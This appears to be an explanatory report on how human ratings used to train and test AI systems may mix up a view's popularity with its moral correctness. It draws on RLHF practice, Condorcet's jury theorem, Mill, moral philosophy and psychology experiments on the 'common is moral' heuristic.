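# Separating popularity from moral correctness in human ratings of AI outputs

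## What raters are asked to judge, and where popularity enters

Companies that build AI systems pay people to compare or score the systems' answers, and use these judgments to train and test the systems. Some answers take a moral stand, openly or by implication, such as when a user asks whether to report a colleague who cheats on expenses. A rater may give such an answer a low score because they think it is morally wrong, or because few people would say it. The score looks the same either way, and the two reactions often occur together, because the views a person finds wrong are often ones that few people around them hold.

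Most psychology studies of how popularity influences moral judgment have used short descriptions of people's actions. Far fewer have used ratings of AI answers, and findings from the first group may not apply to such ratings.

### How ratings train and test a system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model, the text-producing system behind a chatbot, to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences among its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. A rater is anyone paid or asked to score AI outputs for such training.

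OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. The contractors also rated answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and marked yes or no for a list of features. One feature was "expresses moral judgment", but the list had no item for whether that judgment was sound. A few items covered particular harms, such as harmful advice or denigration of a protected group. Raters could express any other moral objection only through the ranking or the overall score, which also reflected everything else that made an answer good or bad.

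The reward model turns the rankings into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues trained it so that the difference between the scores of two answers represents the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If a share $p$ of a large pool of raters prefers answer A to answer B, a perfectly fitted reward model $r$ satisfies

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When 80% of raters prefer A, the score gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. When they split evenly, it is zero. The gap therefore depends only on $p$, the share of raters who prefer A, and not on their reasons. To save money, a single contractor judged most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so the reward model has to estimate $p$ from similar cases. Where several contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues warn that where raters disagree, the average rater's preference may be the wrong target, and give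 the example of text that mainly affects a minority group.

Tests often use the same procedure as training. To evaluate InstructGPT, raters compared its answers to new requests with those of a baseline model. But the contractors were told to put helpfulness first when rating for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently without changing their mind about either. Lambert adds that the answer a rater picks is only better than the alternatives on the screen, all of which may be wrong.

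Other tests compare a system's moral verdicts with a majority label, which treats the answer most human annotators chose as "correct". *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which uses three annotators per example, treats this label as a practical comparison point and explicitly "not as moral ground truth". That caution seems justified by the results in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), in which three people annotated 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On which action was preferable, kappa was only between 0.32 and 0.36. A majority vote settled disagreements, so a label could reflect a two-to-one split.

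Developers now use AI systems as well as people to judge outputs, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning.

Developers sometimes use popularity on purpose. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and focused on preferences that participants shared. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) then published the criteria for a good answer that these participants had rated or written, each scored from −10 to 10. One version of the dataset keeps everything usable, while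 the other keeps up to four high-scoring criteria per prompt that do not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this smaller version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average favoured a criterion that the answer should state a clear moral objection to the discrimination, and another that it should keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short version includes neither. Its criteria are that the answer should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women in leadership, and not encourage men-only advertising. The selection rule drops criteria that score lower or clash with others, and either reason could explain why these two are missing.

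### Popularity and moral quality

An act's popularity is how many people do it, and a view's popularity is how many people hold it or approve of what it recommends. Psychologists similarly distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what most people in a group do, from an injunctive norm, which is what most of them approve of. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, give the example of a library, where most people speak quietly and most approve of speaking quietly. The two norms usually match, but they can differ, as when people approve of sustainable consumption but believe that few practise it. Approval is also not always a moral judgment. In another of the paper's examples, most people think you should eat dessert after dinner, yet many would agree that skipping it is not morally wrong.

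Moral quality is how good or bad an act or answer is by a stated standard other than a count of opinions. The standard might be a list of duties or the effect on the people concerned. This definition leaves open which standard is correct and whether wide agreement is evidence of correctness. For a test, the standard needs to be written down before anyone counts opinions, because otherwise the tester's label is just another opinion.

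A single case can show all three quantities changing separately. Suppose a cashier gives a customer ten pounds too much in change, and the shop takes shortfalls out of the cashier's wages. Suppose also that most customers in the town keep the money when this happens, though most would say, if asked, that one ought to give it back. Keeping it is then a popular act, but the view that keeping it is fine is unpopular. By a standard that forbids profiting from someone else's honest mistake at their expense, keeping the money is wrong. If a year later most people say keeping it is fine, but just as many customers keep it and the cashier still pays, only the popularity of the view has changed. If the shop had instead stopped docking wages, keeping the money would have done the cashier less harm, with no change in what customers did or thought.

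Moral quality also needs to be separated from good manners. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) has annotators rate each item against a moral standard and, separately, against four non-moral ones, including etiquette. An item is kept only if at least two thirds of the annotators agree on which kind of standard applies and it meets some further conditions. This is a sensible way to separate rudeness from wrongness, but the number of annotators who agree still decides which items count as moral.

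### The four cells

When popularity and moral quality vary together, they are confounded, and nobody can tell which of them produced a rating. A test set can separate them by pairing each level of one with each level of the other. With two levels of each, this gives four kinds of item. Popularity here means the popularity of the view expressed.

| Cell | Example answer | Who disputes the moral label |
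|---|---|---|
| Popular-right | "Give the extra change back to the cashier." | Very few people, mostly those who make an exception for large companies |
| Popular-wrong | "There is nothing wrong with eating meat." | Most people, and philosophers who hold that animals have weaker moral claims than humans |
| Unpopular-right | "You are obliged to give a large part of your income to strangers in extreme poverty." | Most people, and philosophers who regard such giving as admirable but not required |
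| Unpopular-wrong | "Here is how to avoid hiring women without getting sued." | The manager who asks, and people who think a system should help with anything legal |

A tester would have to check the assumption that the first three views are popular. The CoVal study provides some data on the fourth. Its participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the system should comply with the manager's request as long as the system's guidance stayed within the law.

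The two middle rows are the useful ones because popularity and the moral label conflict there, but they are also the contested ones. Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights, would call the meat answer wrong, and Peter Singer made the best-known case for the duty to give. A test set could take both labels from Singer, who has also argued against eating animals, but it would then partly measure how far its raters share his utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

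History offers less contentious examples of views that were popular but wrong. In the 1950s, most people in the United States disapproved of marriage between black and white Americans. Advice against such a marriage on grounds of race expressed a popular view then, and few people today would dispute that the advice was wrong. But present-day American raters would consider the view unpopular, so the item no longer belongs in the popular-but-wrong cell. Popular wrongs tend to be least disputed once they have stopped being popular, and if a view is popular now, most raters will, almost by definition, reject the label "wrong" for it.

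A view's popularity therefore has to be stated for a particular group and date. The group that matters most is the one whose opinions the rater has in mind, which may be neither the general public nor the other raters. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A view common among them could be rare among the people who later used the system.

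### Sharing a majority view and being swayed by it

Suppose 100 raters score two answers on a seven-point scale. Eighty of them hold the view that answer A expresses, and twenty hold the view that answer B expresses. Everyone gives 6 to an answer they agree with and 2 to an answer they disagree with. Answer A averages $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 5.2$, and answer B averages 2.8. The popular answer leads by 2.4 points because more raters believe it is right, even though none of them considered what the others believe.

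Conflation means letting popularity change a moral rating when nothing morally relevant has changed. In the example, it would occur if the twenty people who disagree with A raised their rating from 2 to 3 because they heard that eighty others accept it. Conflation would then raise A's average by 0.2, from 5.2 to 5.4, which is small compared with the gap of 2.4 that appears without conflation. Even a strong correlation between popularity and ratings cannot show whether conflation occurred.

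A system trained on ratings that conflate popularity with moral correctness learns to repeat majority opinion, including its mistakes. When raters give their own moral judgments instead, the majority's ratings still train the system toward majority opinion, but the dissenting scores remain in the data, and weighting raters differently can still recover them.

The more direct of two ways to detect whether raters conflate popularity with moral correctness is to change the popularity and keep the content fixed. Deutchman and colleagues described the same behaviours as something either 20% or 80% of people were doing, and measured participants' beliefs before and after they received the figure. They asked separately what participants considered moral and what they thought other people considered moral, which matters because a rater can revise a guess about public opinion without revising a moral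 view. The design is weaker when the number of people doing something affects whether it is wrong. If 80% of the people at a bus stop are queuing, pushing to the front wrongs more people than it would if 20% were, so a shift in the rating would be a reasonable response to the facts. The method therefore needs items in which the number doesn't change who is harmed or what anyone is owed.

The other way is statistical. Researchers record each rater's own view of the matter, then check whether popularity still predicts the rating once they have allowed for it:

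$$\text{rating} = a + b \cdot \text{own view} + c \cdot \text{popularity} + \text{error}.$$

In the example of the 100 raters, $c$ is zero because people who agree with an answer give it a 6 whether or not it is the popular one. With real data, $c$ can overstate or understate the influence of popularity. People may hold popular views with more conviction, which a yes-or-no question about their own view would miss, so $c$ could be above zero even if popularity swayed nobody. Some raters may also have adopted their view years ago because everyone around them held it, and controlling for their own view then removes that influence from $c$. A shift in an experiment therefore seems to be stronger evidence than a correlation that remains after controlling for raters' own views.

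Both methods assume that raters are trying to report their own moral judgment, but the job does not always ask for that. Ouyang and colleagues looked for contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and chose them partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. A rater who marks an answer down because most users would object to it may be following instructions. If the developer then treats that mark as a moral rating, the developer still conflates popularity with moral correctness, and the remedy is to change the instructions.

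## Whether agreement is evidence of moral correctness

A rater who raises an answer's score after learning that most people accept it may be reasoning sensibly. When many people have thought about a question and reached the same verdict, their agreement might be evidence for it, just as matching accounts from several witnesses are evidence of how an accident happened. The strength of this evidence depends on how the people came to agree and on what makes a moral claim correct, which philosophers dispute.

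### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting majorities in 1785. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

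With 101 voters, a majority needs at least 51 votes, so the probability that it is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.55, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right, although each voter does little better than a coin. If $p$ is 0.45, that chance is about 16%, and it falls further as voters are added. The theorem shows how majority voting magnifies a small advantage or disadvantage, but it doesn't help determine which one the voters have.

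Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that someone who discovered they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgments and become usually right. This is an argument that people cannot be systematically worse than chance. It seems fair for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. But moral questions have no agreed answer key, so a person could keep being wrong about some class of them without discovering it. People may also be reliable on one class of question and unreliable on another. Someone with good judgment about broken promises might have poor judgment about low wages that make their own shopping cheaper.

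The assumption of independence is even harder to defend. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can still make the same errors because of common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or inherited concepts. On moral questions, the likely common causes include upbringing, religion, law and the press. Raters who score answers separately may therefore still make the same mistake, for example because they all learned it at school.

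Suppose, for example, that the voters' shared background helps them on 60% of questions, where each is right with probability 0.75, and misleads them on the other 40%, where each is right with probability only 0.25. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, since $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. But a majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second.

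| Number of voters | Majority right: independent, $p = 0.55$ | Majority right: independent, $p = 0.45$ | Majority right: shared background, 0.55 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60% |

A wide margin is also weaker evidence when voters share a background. Suppose 76 of the 101 voters favour one answer, and that beforehand either answer was equally likely to be correct. If the voters are independent with $p = 0.55$, the odds that the 76 are right are $(0.55/0.45)^{51}$, or about 28,000 to 1. If they share a background as described, the odds are only 3 to 2, because we would expect a majority of that size whether the background helped or misled them.

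Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem survives in a weaker form. They replace the competence assumption with the milder assumption that voters face questions they are good at more often than questions they are equally bad at. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty, as in the last column. This conclusion also seems right for moral questions, if people do face more questions that they are good at. Agreement is then some evidence of moral correctness, but beyond a certain point, agreement among more people adds almost nothing.

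A developer who collects scores from many raters learns more when each rater judges alone, even if a single rater would do well to follow the crowd. Dietrich and Spiekermann model voters who each have some chance of copying an opinion leader instead of judging alone. Let $p$ be the probability that a voter judging alone is right. The majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the chance of copying is below $1 - 1/(2p)$, which is only about 9% when $p$ is 0.55. Above that level, the majority goes wrong whenever the leader does.

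### Mill, Williams and the record of past majorities

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for minority opinion in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that anyone who suppresses it assumes their own infallibility. His examples include the Athenian court that put Socrates to death and the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill admired but who persecuted Christians. Mill also argued that a mostly false opinion may contain a part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Even if the opinion is wholly false, he thought, people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget what it means.

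Mill also anticipated the problem that people's judgments may not be independent. He observed that people who distrust their own judgment often rely on that of "the world", but each person's world is the sect, class or country they happen to belong to. The accidents that make someone an Anglican in London, he wrote, would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

These are reasons against silencing people, and they would hold even if most unpopular opinions were false. Mill also thought that a belief deserves trust when it has survived with everyone free to attack it. If so, agreement reached through open argument should count for more than agreement in a place where dissenters lose their jobs, though an opinion poll could show the same percentage in both.

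The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western societies are probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is inductive. Almost every other society has practised systematic oppression, and he suspects that many of those who took part sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, and he finds it hard to believe that his is the first generation to get everything right. He adds that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression.

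The induction counts societies that made at least one terrible mistake, but to judge a particular popular view, we would need to know what share of popular views turned out to be wrong. That share may be fairly small. Romans also thought that people should keep their word and look after their parents, and hardly anyone now thinks they were wrong about that.

Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as the high American incarceration rate, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. Williams considers this a conservative estimate of the risk, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, punishment cannot be both too harsh and too lenient, so the probabilities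 of those two mistakes add in full.

Shared errors weaken Condorcet's case for trusting a majority, but here they raise the probability that a society has made no mistakes. If the 15 mistakes would all occur together or not at all, the probability of having made none is 95%. If no two could occur together, it is 25%. Williams's figure of 95% for the chance that each practice is acceptable is only an illustration, but it shows that a society can be likely to be wrong about something even when any given popular view is likely to be right. His argument is a good reason to expect that some popular views are wrong today, but it doesn't help a tester identify them.

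Historical examples of widely accepted wrongs have a weakness, because "most people" has often meant most of those whose opinions counted. In the 1860 United States census, enslaved people outnumbered free people in both South Carolina and Mississippi. Most free white people there may have thought slavery acceptable, but it is doubtful that most of the population did. Some of the worst wrongs that were considered popular may have had majority support only among the people who benefited.

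A sceptic can also object that hindsight relies on today's majority. We call the defenders of slavery wrong because nearly everyone now does, and in two centuries people may say the same of us. One reply is that the case against slavery can be made without citing present opinion. Slavery's defenders made false claims about the abilities of black people, and gave the interests of the enslaved little or no weight. Readers today may still find this case convincing partly because they grew up after abolition. A second reply works even if we can't be certain which majority is right. The white Southern majority of 1850 and the American majority of today hold contradictory views on slavery, so at least one majority is wrong about a grave matter.

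### Three views of what makes a moral claim true

The second reply assumes that the two majorities disagree about a single question with a single answer. Whether they do depends on what makes a moral claim true.

According to moral realism, moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, so a popular view can be wrong. Williams, who addresses his argument to fellow realists, relies on this. Agreement can still be evidence, but only if something connects people's opinions to the moral facts, as eyesight connects witnesses to an accident. In some experiments, people treat agreement as a sign of objective truth, but that doesn't show that such a connection exists.

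Constructivists hold that what makes a moral claim true is that people would agree on it after suitable reflection, for instance when fully informed and impartial. An opinion poll measures the agreement people have actually reached, which is evidence of moral truth only to the extent that the people polled resemble people who have reflected in this way. In the cashier example, most customers might think it fine to keep the extra change because they assume the shop absorbs the loss, but change their minds on learning that it comes out of the cashier's wages. Their original view would then be popular but wrong by the constructivist standard.

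Relativists hold that moral truth depends on a group's standards, which narrows the gap between popularity and correctness more than the other two views do. If a group's standards are whatever most of its members now approve of, a view that most of them hold cannot be wrong for that group, and the popular-wrong and unpopular-right cells of the test set would be empty.

Even then, people can misjudge what their group thinks. Suppose most people in the cashier's town privately disapprove of keeping the extra money, but they see others keep it and conclude that the town approves. Most of them would then wrongly believe that keeping it is fine by local standards. On a less simple form of relativism, a group's standards are its general principles rather than its verdict on each case, so most members could misapply them.

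Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a hybrid view in which the correct answer is an objective fact specific to the group. Members could presumably be mistaken about that fact too. The group whose standards determine the label also need not be the group in which the tester measures popularity. A relativist can therefore accept a test with all four cells as meaningful, provided the tester names both groups and determines the label separately from popularity.

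### When popularity changes what is right

On any of these views, how many people do something can affect whether it is right, because it can change the facts a moral standard applies to. Driving on the left is right in Britain and dangerous in France solely because of what other drivers do. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) calls this a coordination problem, in which things go best when everyone acts alike.

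Common practice also leads people to rely on one another. If everyone in an office returns the shared van by five, colleagues will plan their evening deliveries around that, and someone who brings it back at six lets them down. In an office with no such habit, the same lateness might inconvenience nobody. Reliance alone doesn't create an obligation, though. A corrupt official may rely on people to keep paying bribes, but they have no duty to continue.

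In other cases popularity makes an act worse. Levine and colleagues studied threshold problems, in which nobody suffers if a few people do something but everyone suffers if many do. In their main example, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no damage, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. A man named John wants to use it, and he knows that nobody else will.

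In one version of the story none of the others is interested in the hook, and 76% of participants said that John may use it. In another version all of them would like to use it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish, and only 44% said that he may. John's use does no actual harm in either version. Levine and colleagues explain the difference by universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. In their model, the probability that a person finds the act acceptable is

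$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}.$$

Here $U(n)$ is how well things go for everyone if $n$ people act, and $n_i$ is the number who would act if they felt free to. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the outcome affects the judgment, and $\beta$ sets how lenient people are when the outcome makes no difference. The probability falls as the damage that would result if everyone interested went ahead increases.

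Another possible explanation for the first result is that participants took the others' restraint as a sign that people there disapproved of the hook, and followed that opinion. A second experiment tested this with two stories in which everyone else was interested in the hook but refused to use it out of commitment to traditional fishing. John's use was acceptable to 51% of participants when the hook threatened the fish above a certain number of users, compared with 93% when any number of people could use it safely. The others' disapproval was the same in both stories, so it cannot explain the gap, and participants seem to have responded to the possible damage.

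Not everyone reasons this way. In a later experiment that varied how many people were interested in using the hook, 55% of participants always accepted John's use of it, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answer depending on the number. These findings also describe how people judge and don't establish whether John does anything wrong. Still, they show that a rater can respond to numbers for a moral reason. Popularity counts in favour of driving on the left in Britain and against using the hook, so no single correction for popularity could work for both.

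### Four ways to label an item without counting opinions

Suppose a tester wants to label the view that it is fine to eat pork from intensive farms. The view is probably popular among the raters, so a majority label would mark it correct. But Williams, who says Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, counts this among the possible catastrophes. A tester who wants a label that doesn't depend on how many raters agree has four main options.

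The tester could argue from premises that the raters accept. Many people who eat pork would agree that it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a small benefit. If intensive farming makes pigs suffer badly, and the pleasure of eating pork is a small benefit, then those premises imply that buying pork is wrong. The main weakness is that a person who is sure that eating pork is fine may decide instead that the premise about suffering was too strong, and logic alone cannot settle whether to give up that premise or the belief about pork. Calling a premise "accepted" also relies on counting opinions, though a count about a general principle can come out differently from one about pork.

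Hindsight is persuasive for old questions because later generations often know more, and sometimes hear from people whom the earlier debate shut out. But we can't yet use it to judge whether eating pork is wrong, and the once-popular views it helps us recognize as wrong, such as opposition to interracial marriage, are usually no longer popular. Relying on hindsight also means assuming that opinion changed because people learned something, when it might have just drifted.

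Expert judgment is available now, and moral philosophers know the arguments and are practised at spotting inconsistency. But nobody can check their judgments against an answer key, so it is hard to show that they are right more often than other people. Williams notes that experts have reached no consensus on moral theories. A vote among philosophers would still measure how popular a view is, and where they do agree, their shared training may be the kind of common cause that makes agreement weak evidence.

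The last option is to ask what people would agree on after they had learned how the farms work, heard the best objections and had time to think. Constructivists would take the result as the truth, and realists could at least take it as better evidence than a poll. But nobody can observe the end of this process. A real panel meets for a few days under rules someone has chosen, and different rules might produce a different verdict. Some people may also reflect for a long time without reaching better views. Althaus names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as two possible reasons in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*.

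An argument from stated premises seems the most practical of the four for questions that people still dispute, because someone who rejects the label can see which premise to challenge. The label should include the condition it depends on, as in "wrong, if serious animal suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating meat". Hindsight is probably better when the tester needs labels that few raters will contest and can accept historical examples.

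### Wei Dai's worry about AI

The lack of a trusted way to reflect on values is central to a worry Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety, raised in the LessWrong post *Morality is Scary* (2021). Researchers who want AI systems to follow human values often picture people as unsure what their values are and willing to correct them by reasoning. Dai thinks this describes moral philosophers and few others, and that most people's moral views have a lot to do with their standing in a group. In a later comment, Dai calls morality "in large part a status game" and adds that people seldom discuss this because doing so lowers their own status.

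If Dai is right, popularity affects moral opinion before anyone rates an answer, because people adopt the views that their group rewards. An AI system that followed those views would repeat the group's mistakes, even though its developers had done what they set out to do. Dai complains that people who worry about AI catastrophe have settled on aligning AI with human values or intentions, and that few have asked "what if we succeeded?"

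Status-seeking weakens agreement as evidence of moral correctness, because a group's members may agree partly because they seek the same reward. Views held for the sake of status can still be true, and in a group that admires honesty and good argument, the wish for status might even lead people toward better views. How far status-seeking explains moral opinion in general is an empirical question, and Dai mostly asserts an answer in the comments rather than demonstrating one.

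Dai hopes for an account of how to reflect on values that is so convincing that everyone comes to accept it. But universal acceptance is itself a form of agreement, and the same bad argument could persuade everyone. Dai also doubts that there is enough time. *Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, at least one of the risks that would remain even if AI never seized control will probably go unsolved.

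A different response is to avoid relying on any single account of morality. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour what they call a parliamentary approach. In the usual version of a moral parliament, several moral theories receive seats in proportion to their plausibility, and their imagined delegates bargain or vote to reach a decision. That limits the damage if one theory is badly wrong. But if whoever allots the seats does so by how many people believe each theory, popularity still decides the outcome.

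## Surveys and experiments on whether common acts seem more moral

Dai's suspicion that people take their moral opinions from their group can be partly tested. Psychologists have mostly tested a narrower claim, that people judge an act more favourably when they believe many others do it. They call this mental shortcut the "common is moral" heuristic.

### Survey evidence

*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) uses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries who took part in the European Values Study, a long-running survey of attitudes across Europe. Respondents rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours are, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex.

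The researchers looked for an association in two ways. For each behaviour, they checked whether the people who thought it more frequent also thought it more justified. For each person, they checked whether the behaviours that person thought more frequent were also the ones they found easier to justify. Both associations tended to be positive.

The two methods have different weaknesses, which helps. Comparing different people's views of tax cheating keeps the seriousness of the act constant, but differences between the people can distort the result. Someone who cheats may know other cheats and also have a motive to excuse cheating, while someone else may tick high numbers on every scale. Comparing one person's ratings of several behaviours avoids the problem of people who rate everything high, but the behaviours vary in seriousness. If people mostly avoid acts they consider grave, those acts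 will be rarer, and the association between commonness and moral approval will appear even if nobody draws moral conclusions from how common an act is.

So the survey is consistent with commonness making acts seem acceptable, but also with two other explanations. People may do more of what they already find acceptable, or their own conduct may shape both how common they think an act is and how they judge it.

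The association can be very strong when researchers average answers over many people. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect) between how common and how appropriate people worldwide considered 150 behaviours in particular settings. Averaging cancels out disagreements between individuals, so we should expect a weaker correlation in any one person's answers. "Appropriate" covers manners as well as morals. The paper leaves open whether norms shape behaviour, behaviour shapes norms, or both.

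Eriksson and colleagues predicted that the association would be stronger among less religious people, who are less likely to take their moral judgments from religious authorities and so might rely more on what others do. The association was somewhat stronger in this group by both methods, which mildly supports the shortcut. But if very religious people called most of the eight behaviours unjustifiable, their answers would have varied little, which alone could have weakened the association among them.

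### Word associations and memory

*Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) begins with an implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. If they are faster when words for "common" and "moral" share a key than when "common" shares a key with the opposite of "moral", researchers infer that people associate the two ideas. The association was strong, but it might partly reflect that both words sound reassuring, so the later experiments with whole statements are more informative.

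In those experiments, participants who learned that a behaviour was common tended to infer that people ought to do it, and those who learned that people ought to do it tended to infer that it was common. Both inferences have some basis, since people often avoid what they think is wrong. In recall tasks, however, participants also confused the two kinds of information. Someone who had read that most people tip waiters might later remember reading that people should tip them. This error would matter for a rater who has learned many facts about what people do and can no longer tell those facts apart from reasons to do it.

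Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas also found that information about how common a behavior was influenced participants' own moral judgments, even when that information was about another country. This result comes closer than the others to showing that people conflate commonness with morality, because participants had no need to fit in with the people described.

### Selfish and generous players

In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments that controlled how common selfish and altruistic behaviour was. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and either keeps it or invests some of it for the group's benefit. After each round, participants judged whether the players' choices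 were right or wrong and whether the players should lose money for them.

Participants rated altruistic choices as more moral than selfish ones overall. But they rated both kinds as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players made them than when few did. The frequency of selfish choices also affected whether participants would spend their own money to punish them, so the effect was not limited to ratings.

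The result for selfish choices is hard to interpret because observers may be responding to unfairness rather than popularity. Suppose four players receive 10 coins each, and whatever they put into a shared pot doubles before they divide it equally. If three players put in everything and one keeps his coins, he ends with 25 and the others with 15. If all four keep their coins, each ends with 10. In both cases, a player who keeps his coins leaves each of the other players 5 coins worse off than contributing them would, but in the first case he also profits from people who were more generous than he was. An observer could reasonably judge him more harshly for that.

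*Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* reports three experiments, with 905 people, that varied how common an action was and how much inequality it caused. Participants judged the same difference in payoffs less harshly when it came from a common action than from a rare one. Unfairness therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of commonness on moral judgment.

More surprisingly, Lindstrom and colleagues found that altruistic choices seemed more moral when they were common. We might expect people to admire someone who contributes alone more than someone who contributes along with everyone else, since in the worked example the lone contributor ends with 5 coins while the others end with 15. In studies with 2,562 Americans, Law, Wu and Capozzoli found that participants judged disapproved acts less harshly when the acts were common, as in the game, but judged approved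 acts to be more moral when the acts were rare. The pattern held when the researchers changed the norms around a single act, so it cannot be due only to rare good acts being more demanding.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "moral", which can mean either "what one should do" or "worthy of praise". People may see contributing as a duty when everyone does it but as heroic when only one person does. A rater who gives an AI answer a single moral score could use either meaning, so a good but rare recommendation might gain or lose points for being rare.

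Participants in the experiments by Lindstrom and colleagues also judged common behaviours faster than rare ones, which the researchers take as a sign that commonness makes judging easier. Practice might contribute, because people see common behaviour more often. The researchers could account for the moral ratings with social impact theory, an older model of conformity. The theory usually gives the influence of $N$ people as $sN^t$, where $s$ is the strength of each person's influence and $t$ is less than 1. If $t$ is 0.5, four people have twice the influence of one person, and sixteen have four times as much.

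Finally, they simulated populations whose members used the shortcut. Moral norms in these populations stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly, as real norms sometimes do. This makes sense if people also tend to do what they find acceptable. A common practice then persists because being common makes it seem right, but once enough people have abandoned it, the same process favours its replacement. The simulation shows that the shortcut is enough to produce this pattern, but not whether any particular norm changed for this reason. People might also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

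### The same act at 20% and at 80%

The game experiments show people a whole group in action, which changes several things at once. Deutchman and colleagues varied little besides a number. They ran six studies with 2,671 people recruited online. The first was a pilot, and the other five followed the same basic steps.

Participants read short stories about everyday acts and rated each act from 0 to 100 on several questions, including the four in the table below. They then answered ten trivia questions, which made the purpose of the study less obvious. Next, one group reread the stories with 20% added, for instance as 2 people out of 10, and the other group reread them with 80%. Both groups then answered the questions again.

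The acts included breaches of convention (talking in a library), unfair acts (cheating on a test), harmful acts (stealing a colleague's lunch) and matters of preference (wearing socks with sandals). The early studies also included good acts, but participants rated these so highly at the start that the ratings had little room to rise. The researchers dropped the good acts, so the pooled results below cover only acts that people tend to view negatively. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings are spread, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

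| What participants rated | Change after reading "80%" | Change after reading "20%" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 (0.63 to 1.00) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 (0.39 to 0.53) | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.02) |
| How moral they personally think it is | +0.007 (−0.03 to 0.04) | −0.08 (−0.13 to −0.02) |
| How likely they are to do it | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) |

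Reading how common an act was changed participants' beliefs about other people far more than it changed their own moral views. Reading that 80% of people did something had no detectable effect on how moral participants personally thought it was, and reading that 20% did it had a very small effect.

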